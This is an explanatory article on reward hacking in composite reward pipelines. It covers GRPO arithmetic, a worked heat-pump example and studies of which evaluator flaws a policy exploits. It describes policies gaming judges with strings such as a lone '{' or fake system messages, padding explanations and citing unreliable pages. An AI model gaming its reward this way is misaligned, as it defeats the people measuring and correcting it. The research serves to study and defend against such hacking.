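# How Reinforcement Learning Exploits the Evaluators Inside Composite Reward Pipelines

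## What a composite reward pipeline is

A composite reward pipeline is an automatic grading system for language models in which several evaluators together produce one score. Developers use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, the pipeline scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent. One evaluator may search for sources, another may run code, and another may write objections. Often another language model, the judge, reads their reports and gives the final score.

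A composite reward pipeline catches errors that a single scorer misses. It also has more parts that can err, and the model being trained can gain reward by exploiting an error in any of them. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the designers meant it to measure, or while making it worse.

### Reinforcement learning on a language model

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats the language model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that selects actions. Each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a finished answer is a long sequence of these actions. For each prompt, the training program samples several answers from the policy and passes each one to a scorer. It then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring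 answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

For mathematics and code, the scorer can be simple. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes how DeepSeek had its models try different approaches to such problems and gave a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. When there is no answer key, developers commonly use either a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or a language model with written grading instructions.

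Whatever the scorer, the quantity that training pushes up has the same form. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write it as

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} p_{\theta}(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is a possible output, $p_{\theta}(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ produces it, and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. Nothing in the expression refers to whether an answer is true or useful. If truth is to matter at all, it has to come in through $R$.

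One way to carry out the update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *WildTrace* (2026) describes as widely used for language models. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate how much reward to expect, and compares each answer's reward with that estimate. (The literature calls this network a critic, but it is unrelated to the critics in a reward pipeline, which write or score objections.) GRPO drops the second network and so needs less memory. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the others. If two answers out of eight score 1 and the rest score 0, the two become more likely and the six less likely, each by an amount that depends on its "advantage" over the group. If all eight score the same, none has an advantage.

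A wrong answer that the scorer fails to catch is reinforced as strongly as a right answer with the same score. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that this stops the policy from degenerating into gibberish that scores well. The penalty helps much less against an exploit written in fluent, ordinary prose, because such prose is close to what the starting model would have written.

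### Why one scorer becomes several

A page-long research answer may contain a dozen factual claims, and a scorer that gives the whole page one number tends to grade its appearance. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) measured this on RM-Bench, a test in which the scorer must pick the correct one of two responses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, was right on 76.7% of the normal items but only 34.6% of the hard ones, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

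Their alternative, RewardAgent, uses a separate component to check facts. This component finds the claims on which the two responses differ, writes queries about them, gathers evidence from a search engine or a language model's memory, and scores both responses against that evidence. RewardAgent, built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, got 60.2% of the hard items right, compared with 15.0% when GPT-4o mini judged the responses directly.

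Models that only read text are bad at checking mechanical requirements, such as letter counts. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants a letter written entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. The open model Qwen3-8B, working from the text alone, counted 23 in one response and 20 in the other. It preferred the second, and one reason it gave was that 20 was the higher count. TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues trained to write and run Python, counted 58 and 60, found that the second response was not all in capitals, and picked the first. The judge also needed training to use the tool well. On IFBench, a test of such constraints, Qwen3-8B fell from 61.3% to 52.5% when it was given a code tool without being trained to use it, while the two trained judges of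 the same size reached 68.9% and 74.3%.

Proofs and long calculations need checking at each step. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker shown only the final answer cannot tell a careful derivation from a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning. Developers therefore use process reward models, which score each step of a solution, or systems that translate the steps into formal statements and test them one at a time.

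When the policy is an agent that acts on files and accounts, the evidence needed to judge it may not be in its answer. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to track a month's spending and update a savings report. It replies "Done—report updated". The 51 recorded events behind that reply include account data showing $1,832.48 of Amazon purchases, but the saved report shows $1,147. A judge that reads only the reply cannot find the mismatch.

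### A running example

Take an imaginary pipeline for research answers. The prompt is "How well do heat pumps heat houses in very cold winters?", and the policy writes four paragraphs with citations. The pipeline then works through the answer in this order:

| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extractor | The answer | A list of separate factual claims, say twelve |
| Retriever | Each claim | Passages from the web that bear on it |
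| Fact-checker | Each claim with its passages | A verdict: supported, contradicted or no evidence |
| Critic | The question and the answer | Written objections, for instance that the answer ignores running costs |
| Judge | The question, the answer, the verdicts and the objections | A score from 0 to 10 |

The fact-checker and the critic are intermediate evaluators, which means their verdicts are inputs to the final score. The extractor and the retriever don't give verdicts, but they determine the fact-checker's inputs.

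Suppose the fact-checker marks ten claims as supported, one as contradicted and one as lacking evidence, and the judge gives the answer a 6. GRPO compares that 6 with the scores of other answers to the same question. The update doesn't use the list of claims or the table of verdicts. If the extractor missed a thirteenth claim, which was false, the only effect on training is a score that is perhaps a point too high.

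Each part has counterparts in published systems. For example, the judge in *EvoMAS* (2026) runs web searches to check facts, then returns written feedback and a reward of 0 or 1.

### How the parts join

The simplest way of combining evaluators is to add up their scores. RewardAgent does this with the formula

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y$ the response, $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ the score from the ordinary reward model, and each $a_i$ the score from one checking component. Peng and colleagues call the part that does the adding a "judger", but it is plain arithmetic, with $\lambda$ and every $w_i$ set to 1.0. In a sum, a gain on one component can make up for a loss on another, so a polished response with a false claim in it may still come out ahead. A component that hands out points too easily contributes them in full.

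A language model chooses the checks in the set $A_x$ based on the instruction, such as fact-checking for a history question or a generated Python script for a word limit. This step, called routing, saves money but can introduce mistakes. When Peng and colleagues replaced the router's choices with the correct ones, the version of RewardAgent built on the small model Llama3-8B rose from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench, another test with pairs of responses. The version built on GPT-4o mini gained only about two points. RewardAgent's router reads the instruction but not the response, so the policy cannot directly influence which checks run.

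Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent by having it pick the best of 32 sampled answers and label fixed pairs of better and worse answers for training. They did not run online reinforcement learning, which they considered too expensive, so no policy had repeated rounds to find RewardAgent's weak points.

In a veto, unlike a sum, one failed check brings the reward to zero, however good the rest. Xu and colleagues used a rule of this type to train TIR-Judge. A wrong verdict received nothing, even if the formatting was good, whereas in a sum good formatting could have made up for it. A correct verdict received 0.1 if the output broke the required format or the code failed, and 1.0 otherwise. The policy here was the judge itself, and Xu and colleagues leave the use of TIR-Judge to train other models for later work.

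The running example is another type of pipeline, in which a judge weighs reports from other components. *VeriCUA* (2026) builds one for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its judge first examines the agent's list of actions and latest screenshots. If these don't show whether the agent succeeded, the judge sends a list of checks to a separate model, the probe, which inspects the live machine and returns a status and supporting observations for each check. The judge then declares success if every check is satisfied and failure if any is violated. Otherwise, the verdict is uncertain.

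Researchers call such designs agent-as-a-judge, a term that *AJ-Bench* (2026) traces to Zhuge and colleagues. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines them by what the evaluator does. An ordinary language-model judge reads a fixed set of text and gives a verdict. An agentic judge must run at least one check that obtains evidence, tests something specific or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check, and it must use the result in its verdict. An exchange in which a critic attacks an answer, a defender replies and a judge then scores the risk qualifies, but asking five copies of a model for an overall score and taking a vote does not.

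Sanayei and colleagues combine a judge of this kind with a veto. In their system, called Sauron, an investigator searches the agent's records and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate verifier checks each claim against its source and rejects any that does not match. The investigator then proposes a verdict for each grading criterion, and a final component accepts the verdict only if the verified claims support it. Criteria still open when the budget runs out count as failed.

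How much tools help an agentic judge depends on whether the evidence it needs is in the text it is given or has to be found elsewhere. You et al. compared five agentic judges with three reasoning reward models that use no tools, on standard sets of response pairs, and found no consistent advantage for the agentic judges. On JudgeBench, the best tool-free model scored 67.7%. The best agentic judge, TIR-Judge, scored 66.7%, and the other four scored between 44.8% and 51.9%. These tests supply most of the information a judge needs, so there is little further evidence to seek.

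The result was very different on 100 episodes of personal-assistant work, where much of the evidence was in files and logs. Sauron reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.96 against human labels, while a judge that saw only the agent's response reached 0.65. Sauron also caught 97% of the failures that Sanayei and colleagues planted in other episodes, and raised false alarms on 2% of clean ones. These are strong results for grading finished work, but weaker evidence of how Sauron would perform as a reward, because the planted failures came from templates and not from a policy trained against it.

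### Reward hacking, and where the error enters

The idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it is usually called Goodhart's law, and it is older than language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Over all possible randomised policies, the only exceptions are trivial cases where one of the two rewards is constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured the effect, using a larger reward model in place of the true preferences. As a policy was optimised against the smaller reward model, that model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell.

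Both works treat the reward as a single function. In a pipeline, it also matters where the error enters. The heat-pump answer can earn an undeserved 9 in two ways. In the first, the fact-checker correctly marks a central claim as contradicted, but the judge still scores the answer highly because the prose is confident. In the second, the policy words the false claim so loosely that the extractor leaves it out, or cites a web page that repeats the same error, and the fact-checker reports that every claim has support. The judge's instructions call for a 9 on such a report, so the judge works as designed and the error enters before the judge scores the answer.

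Giving the judge hand-checked verdicts for the same answer separates the two cases. If the score drops, the error came from upstream. The distinction also affects the remedy. A more capable judge may resist confident prose, but its ability does not help if the report it receives is wrong and it cannot check the sources. You et al. call the problem "upstream lock-in" and note that a verdict can look well supported when the evidence behind it is bad.

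This can happen without an adversary. When Peng and colleagues had the GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent take its evidence from a search engine instead of the model's own memory, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. They suspect that noisy or irrelevant search results caused the drop.

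## How training finds the weakest evaluator

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, for almost any imperfect reward, some policy can hack it. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach that policy. A pipeline may have many flaws, but each one affects training only if the policy writes something that triggers it.

### Exposure

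An exploit earns reward when the policy produces it and the evaluator accepts it. Propensity is the rate at which the policy produces a given kind of wrong output before it has earned any reward for doing so. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of those outputs that the evaluator accepts. Their product is the exploit's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{FPR}$$

Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of rewards that the exploit earns per step.

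In a training step of 256 answers, an exploit that makes up 2% of them and passes half the time earns about 2.6 rewards. Another that passes 90% of the time but makes up only 0.2% of the answers earns about 0.5. An auditor who tested only the evaluator would rank the rare exploit as more dangerous, although the common one earns over five times as many rewards. Rewards also make the model more likely to repeat an exploit, so an early lead tends to grow.

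### An experiment with planted exploits

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which flaw a policy exploits first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. The only evaluator was a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer and gave the whole reward. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, recorded which answers were actually correct.

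Lyu and colleagues measured each judge's false positive rate by submitting each of 14 patterns as the answer to 471 problems. Thirteen of the patterns came from an earlier study of answer matchers. The 14 included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim that the answer is correct.

Propensity was harder to study because only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%. Each judge's flaws stayed the same across the versions, so any change in the outcome came from the change in the policy's habits.

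There were 36 main training runs with GRPO, each lasting 300 steps:

- 24 runs combined four judges, three versions of the policy, and either hard or easy problems.
- 9 runs tested three further judges on hard problems.
- 3 control runs used a policy without planted patterns.

An exploit counted as having taken hold when the rate of accepted wrong answers with that pattern rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests. In all 12 runs where this happened, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure. It had the highest FPR in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

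Six further runs sharpened the contrast by using only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. The table shows two of these runs.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Expected rewards per step | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
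| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Unsupported claim that the answer is correct | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict how well it resisted exploitation. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of another judge, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% against 93.3%). But it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original in one run.

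FPR alone still separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones fairly well. A randomly chosen pattern that the policy exploited had a higher FPR than a randomly chosen one that it did not 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure had a clearer advantage in identifying which pattern the policy exploited first.

The experiment is good evidence about which planted exploit wins, but much weaker evidence about how often exploits arise without planting. No pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step took hold in the main runs. Without planting, even a judge that accepted every pattern would have given fewer than 0.03 expected rewards per step, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. The policy was also small, and the detectors could find only the 14 known patterns.

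### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploits that took hold did so on hard problems, meaning those that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO's arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers to a prompt, giving 1 to each accepted answer and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is $q$, and the standard deviation, with the usual small-sample correction, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantage of an accepted answer is

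$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges with exploitable flaws accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. Taking the middle of each range:

- For $q = 0.21$, the advantage is $\sqrt{5.53/1.68} \approx 1.81$.
- For $q = 0.64$, it is $\sqrt{2.52/5.12} \approx 0.70$.

An accepted exploit therefore pushes the policy about 2.6 times as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one. Depending on the prompts, the same exploit against the same judge can be harmless or ruinous.

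Rejected answers matter too, because each has a negative advantage of $-\sqrt{7q/(8(1-q))}$. For an exploit with false-positive rate $f$, averaging over acceptances and rejections gives

$$\bar{A} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\;\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

This is positive only if $f$ is greater than $q$, so an exploit spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the average answer in the group. For example, an exploit that passes half the time will spread when 21% of answers pass and shrink when 64% do.

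Lyu and colleagues saw this condition at work when they repeated four runs with a rule blocking one pattern. Exposure correctly identified the new winner in three of them. In the fourth, it pointed to text posing as a system message, but the judge accepted that text only 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall. With so little margin, the pattern did not become more common, and another took over. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original winner, it delayed the first takeover by only 10 and 20 steps.

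The same condition explains why the first exploit doesn't always last. Once the exploit fills most of each group, $q$ rises towards the exploit's acceptance rate, leaving it little advantage. A pattern with a higher FPR can then overtake it if the policy still samples that pattern. Exposure at the start predicts the first exploit, but FPR matters more for what follows. In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the policy first learned to answer with a lone "{", which passed 69% of the time. "Thought process:", which passed 86% of the time, took hold 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other, and had replaced "{" by the end of both.

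### From one judge to a pipeline

The same reasoning extends to a pipeline, where an exploit may have to pass a component and then the judge. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. For an exploit that works by fooling an intermediate evaluator,

$$\text{exposure} = p \times a \times j$$

where $p$ is the propensity, $a$ is the chance that the component wrongly accepts the output, and $j$ is the chance that the judge then follows the component's verdict.

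For the heat-pump question, an answer counts as accepted if the judge gives it 8 or more. The judge is strong, but the fact-checker is weak. The policy makes two kinds of error. In 4% of answers, it confidently states a false claim. The fact-checker catches the claim, and the judge overlooks that verdict only 2% of the time. In 1% of answers, the policy cites an unreliable web page that repeats the false claim. The fact-checker accepts the page 60% of the time, and the judge follows the fact-checker 95% of the time.

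| Exploit | Calculation for 256 answers | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|
| Confident prose, aimed at the judge | 256 × 0.04 × 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Unreliable page, aimed at the fact-checker | 256 × 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.95 | 1.46 |

Bad citations are a quarter as common but earn about seven times as many rewards, so training will tend to produce more answers with bad citations, even though the judge makes few mistakes of its own.

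Replacing the judge with one that overlooks contradicted claims half as often cuts the first figure to 0.10 and leaves the second at 1.46. Improving the fact-checker so that it accepts the page only 10% of the time cuts the second figure to 0.24. The two routes are then almost equally exposed, so further work on the fact-checker alone would achieve little.

The effect of training on the bad citation also depends on how hard the prompt is. The citation gets through the whole pipeline 57% of the time (0.60 × 0.95). It becomes more common if the question is hard and the pipeline accepts 21% of answers to it, and less common if the question is easier and the pipeline accepts 64%.

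These rates have to be measured on answers that use the exploit. A fact-checker that judges 95% of ordinary claims correctly may still accept most claims backed by a particular kind of page. Similarly, $j$ has to be measured on answers that the fact-checker has wrongly passed, because the judge might reject those more often than it rejects answers in general.

### What sums and vetoes change

Now suppose there is no judge, and a formula combines the fact-checker's verdict with a critic's. An answer with the bad citation passes the fact-checker 60% of the time and the critic 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the formula adds one point for each pass, 68% of these answers earn some reward. If it requires both passes, only 12% do. With 2.56 such answers in a step, adding the points rewards 1.7 exploits, and requiring both passes rewards 0.3. Requiring both helps less if the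 two components miss the same bad answers. If the fact-checker also misses every bad answer that the critic misses, 20% earn the reward.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a reward that added a correctness score to a bonus for grounding answers in evidence, then subtracted penalties for cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. This reward produced better behaviour than correctness alone, but every term counted whether or not the answer was right, and the model exploited this.

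Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied overoptimization of rewards built from several learned reward models. Raising a component's score improves the text only up to a point. They found that correlation between the components significantly affects where that point lies, so testing each component separately can put the limit in the wrong place. Their method adjusts the components' weights during training to keep every component's score within its useful range.

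A summed reward can fail even when every component scores correctly. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Shifting weight during training towards whichever reward was lagging raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 55.9% to 60.7%, whereas training with fixed weights lowered it to 37.5%.

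*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining a correctness reward with another reward. In one experiment, answers shorter than 200 tokens earned the extra reward. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, which solved 7.6% of the problems before training.

| Rule for combining correctness and brevity | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
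|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 for correctness, 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Veto: reward only if correct and brief | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate: brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

The nine-token answers were bare guesses. A weight of only 0.1 did so much damage because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, the only rewards are 0.1 for brief answers and 0 for long ones. After the division, a brief wrong answer has the same advantage as it would if brevity were worth a full point.

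The veto also failed because it gave no reward to long correct solutions, which left the model no incentive to work through a problem. A quick guess was always brief, so it was rewarded whenever it happened to be right. Under the gate, a correct answer receives half the reward at any length and the other half if it is also brief. An incorrect answer receives nothing.

In this test, a version of Moskovitz and colleagues' constraint method did no better than summing the rewards, at 22.2%. Li and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model with two pass-or-fail rewards, that GRPO settles on the easier reward regardless of how the policy initially behaves. The proof covers rules for combining the rewards that treat both alike and give credit for earning only one.

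A veto or gate in a pipeline is only as reliable as the component that decides what to block. Li and colleagues used a check against known correct answers. If the weak fact-checker from the heat-pump example were used instead, an answer citing the unreliable page would still pass 60% of the time.

### Corrupting one stage at a time

An experimenter must know the true reward of every answer to learn how errors in different places affect training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses access-control rules, which decide whether software may perform an action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features determine any decision.

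The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to explain decisions by naming the features responsible. The exact reward was highest when the policy named all the features that mattered and no others. Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of faulty verifier, each corrupting one stage of the reward calculation, and trained against them one at a time. The experiment isolates stages within a single verifier and does not test several evaluators working together.

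Each verifier's selection error, measured before training, is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations that differ in true quality. A tie counts as half an error, so a verifier that cannot tell the two apart scores 0.5. The policy's exact reward was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final values, they are from two runs.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Exact reward after training |
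|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Has no penalty for extra features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy extraction | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
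| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.023 to 0.042, depending on the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A language model reads which features the explanation names | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier produced the clearest hack. Naming every feature is always enough to determine the decision, so the policy padded its explanations with unnecessary features. In one example, it named eight features when only three mattered. On cases held back from training, the faulty verifier's score reached 0.940 while the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations' word count did not increase, so a length check would have missed the padding.

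The outcome-only verifier failed less visibly. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group scored the same and had zero advantage. The policy received no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps.

Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations above their true value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. They related the damage, meaning the reward lost compared with exact training, to selection error $s$ and the share $u$ of steps that gave any learning signal:

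$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic errors did about 2.3 times as much damage. Optimistic verifiers reward bad behaviour that the policy can learn, while pessimistic ones mostly withhold reward from good behaviour.

Ten further runs, with different software and two base models, reproduced the direction of these results more reliably than their size. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in every run, and the effect was statistically clear in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Optimistic errors were again worse, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

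The language-model judge did no measurable harm. Training against it ended at 0.865, while the two runs with the exact reward averaged 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected reward hacking because the judge's scores were too generous early in training. But the judge usually ranked explanations in the right order, and GRPO compares answers with one another, so a judge that is equally generous to all of them does little damage.

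This was one run, in which the judge only identified the features that an explanation named and a program did the rest of the scoring. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the judges determined the whole reward, and the policies they scored already had planted bad habits. The two findings are compatible, and neither supports a general conclusion about language-model judges.

### How much noise is tolerable

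Researchers disagree about how accurate a verifier needs to be. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue that training can tolerate some verifier errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and scored its programs with unit tests. They picked groups of answers at random, with a set probability, and reversed every test result in them. Training without reversals raised the average score from 0.487 to 0.890. The final score was within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, about two points lower with 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. At 20%, the uncertainty was larger than the effect, ranging from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

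The arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses all the advantages. If that happens with probability $e$, the average advantage is

$$(1-e)A + e(-A) = (1-2e)A$$

Ignoring clipping, which limits the size of individual updates, the average update at 20% noise is 60% as strong but still in the right direction. Errors in individual answers' results did more harm than errors that reversed whole groups, because they scramble the ranking within a group. When each answer had a 10% chance of having all its results reversed, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed at the same rate.

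Random errors also give the policy nothing to exploit. If the verifier flips 20% of verdicts at random, it accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The average acceptance rate lies between the two, so every kind of wrong answer scores below average and becomes less likely. A systematic flaw, however, can give one kind of wrong answer an acceptance rate near 100%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested that difference on sums with decimal numbers. Random noise slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematically rejecting correct answers had the same effect, even when the verifier rejected everything written in English. In that case, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

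When the verifier systematically accepted wrong answers, it did lasting damage, and how much depended on the habit it rewarded. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off below what training without these errors achieved. When it accepted any answer containing "python" instead, the policy wrote code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

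The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. One verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but training ended with a worse result. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the policy learned from the one-sided verifier to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their random noise does not represent persistent blind spots, and their runs with real model verifiers were less reassuring. When a 30-billion-parameter model predicted the test results, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the best score was 0.704, and the score on real tests later fell while the verifier's reward kept rising. That pattern is consistent with reward hacking, but they did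 only one run per verifier.

Incorrect reference answers are persistent errors too, since the same problem misleads the policy every time it comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that some earlier reports that training tolerates incorrect answers were wrong because the supposedly incorrect data contained correct ones. After they removed those, models trained on incorrect answers did 8% to 10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct answers. When the task was to turn questions into database queries, human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%.

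The evidence suggests that training can tolerate moderate random noise in a simple pass-or-fail or test-based reward, but this finding does not extend to errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Random noise also does more harm when a reward depends on many small verdicts. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupted about 80% of the explanations, and the policy finished below its starting level. In the heat-pump pipeline, a fact-checker that errs independently on 5% of claims would give at least one wrong verdict on 46% of twelve-claim answers.

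## Exploiting retrieval and fact-checking components

A factuality reward scores an answer by checking its claims against outside sources, as the extractor, retriever and fact-checker do in the heat-pump pipeline. Often a formula replaces the judge and turns the verdicts into a score. A policy can raise its score by getting a false claim past the fact-checker, for instance by citing an unreliable page. It can also raise its score when every verdict is correct, by changing which claims it makes, how many, or how much of the wording it copies.

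### From an answer to a set of verdicts

VeriScore, a scoring system for long answers, extracts only the claims that a search could confirm or refute. A sentence such as "Heat pumps are worth considering" contains no such claim, so vague writing leaves less for the fact-checker to examine. Extraction is also unstable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports running VeriScore twice on the same responses and getting identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

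VeriScore then searches the web for each claim and compares the claim with ten results. The score depends heavily on the source. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead, precision (the share of extracted claims that the evidence supports) fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. A policy can therefore raise its score by keeping to facts that the chosen source covers.

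VeriScore, the fact-checker, gives a true claim without evidence the same label as a false one. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many of the claims it rejected were sound. Training on these verdicts favours easy, well-documented claims over obscure ones, even when the obscure ones would be more useful to the reader.

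### How true but irrelevant claims raise the score

The last step is the formula. FactGRPO, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues studied, uses

$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1 \log(1+S) + \lambda_2 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. The first term is close to precision, the second rewards detail, and the third comes from a language-model judge. An answer whose reasoning breaks the required format gets −1 instead.

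Adding one supported claim always raises the first term, from $S/(T+1)$ to $(S+1)/(T+2)$. This is an increase whenever $T+1 > S$, which always holds because the number of supported claims, $S$, cannot exceed the total number of claims, $T$. The second term also rises, so only the relevance term can offset these increases.

Suppose the heat-pump answer makes 12 claims, and the evidence supports 10 of them. The policy then adds eight true statements that don't help answer the question, such as the year Anders Celsius was born. Suppose also that both weights are 0.1 and that the relevance score falls from 1 to 0.5.

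| Part of the reward | Original answer | With eight irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|
| $S/(1+T)$ | 10/13 = 0.77 | 18/21 = 0.86 |
| $0.1 \times \log(1+S)$ | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| $0.1 \times \text{relevance}$ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.11 | 1.20 |

The answer is worse, but its reward is higher. $\lambda_2$ would have to be nearly 0.3 to cancel the gain. FactGRPO's released code sets $\lambda_1$ to zero, which removes the explicit bonus for detail, but the total in this example would still rise from 0.87 to 0.91.

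This resembles the padding that Arunkumar and colleagues found under an optimistic verifier, except that here the fact-checker correctly marks each added claim as true. The fault lies in how the formula uses those results.

Deleting doubtful claims can raise the score even more. If the policy drops the two unsupported claims and adds nothing, the first term becomes 10/11, or 0.91. This may improve the output if the claims were false, or make it worse if they were true but hard to find evidence for.

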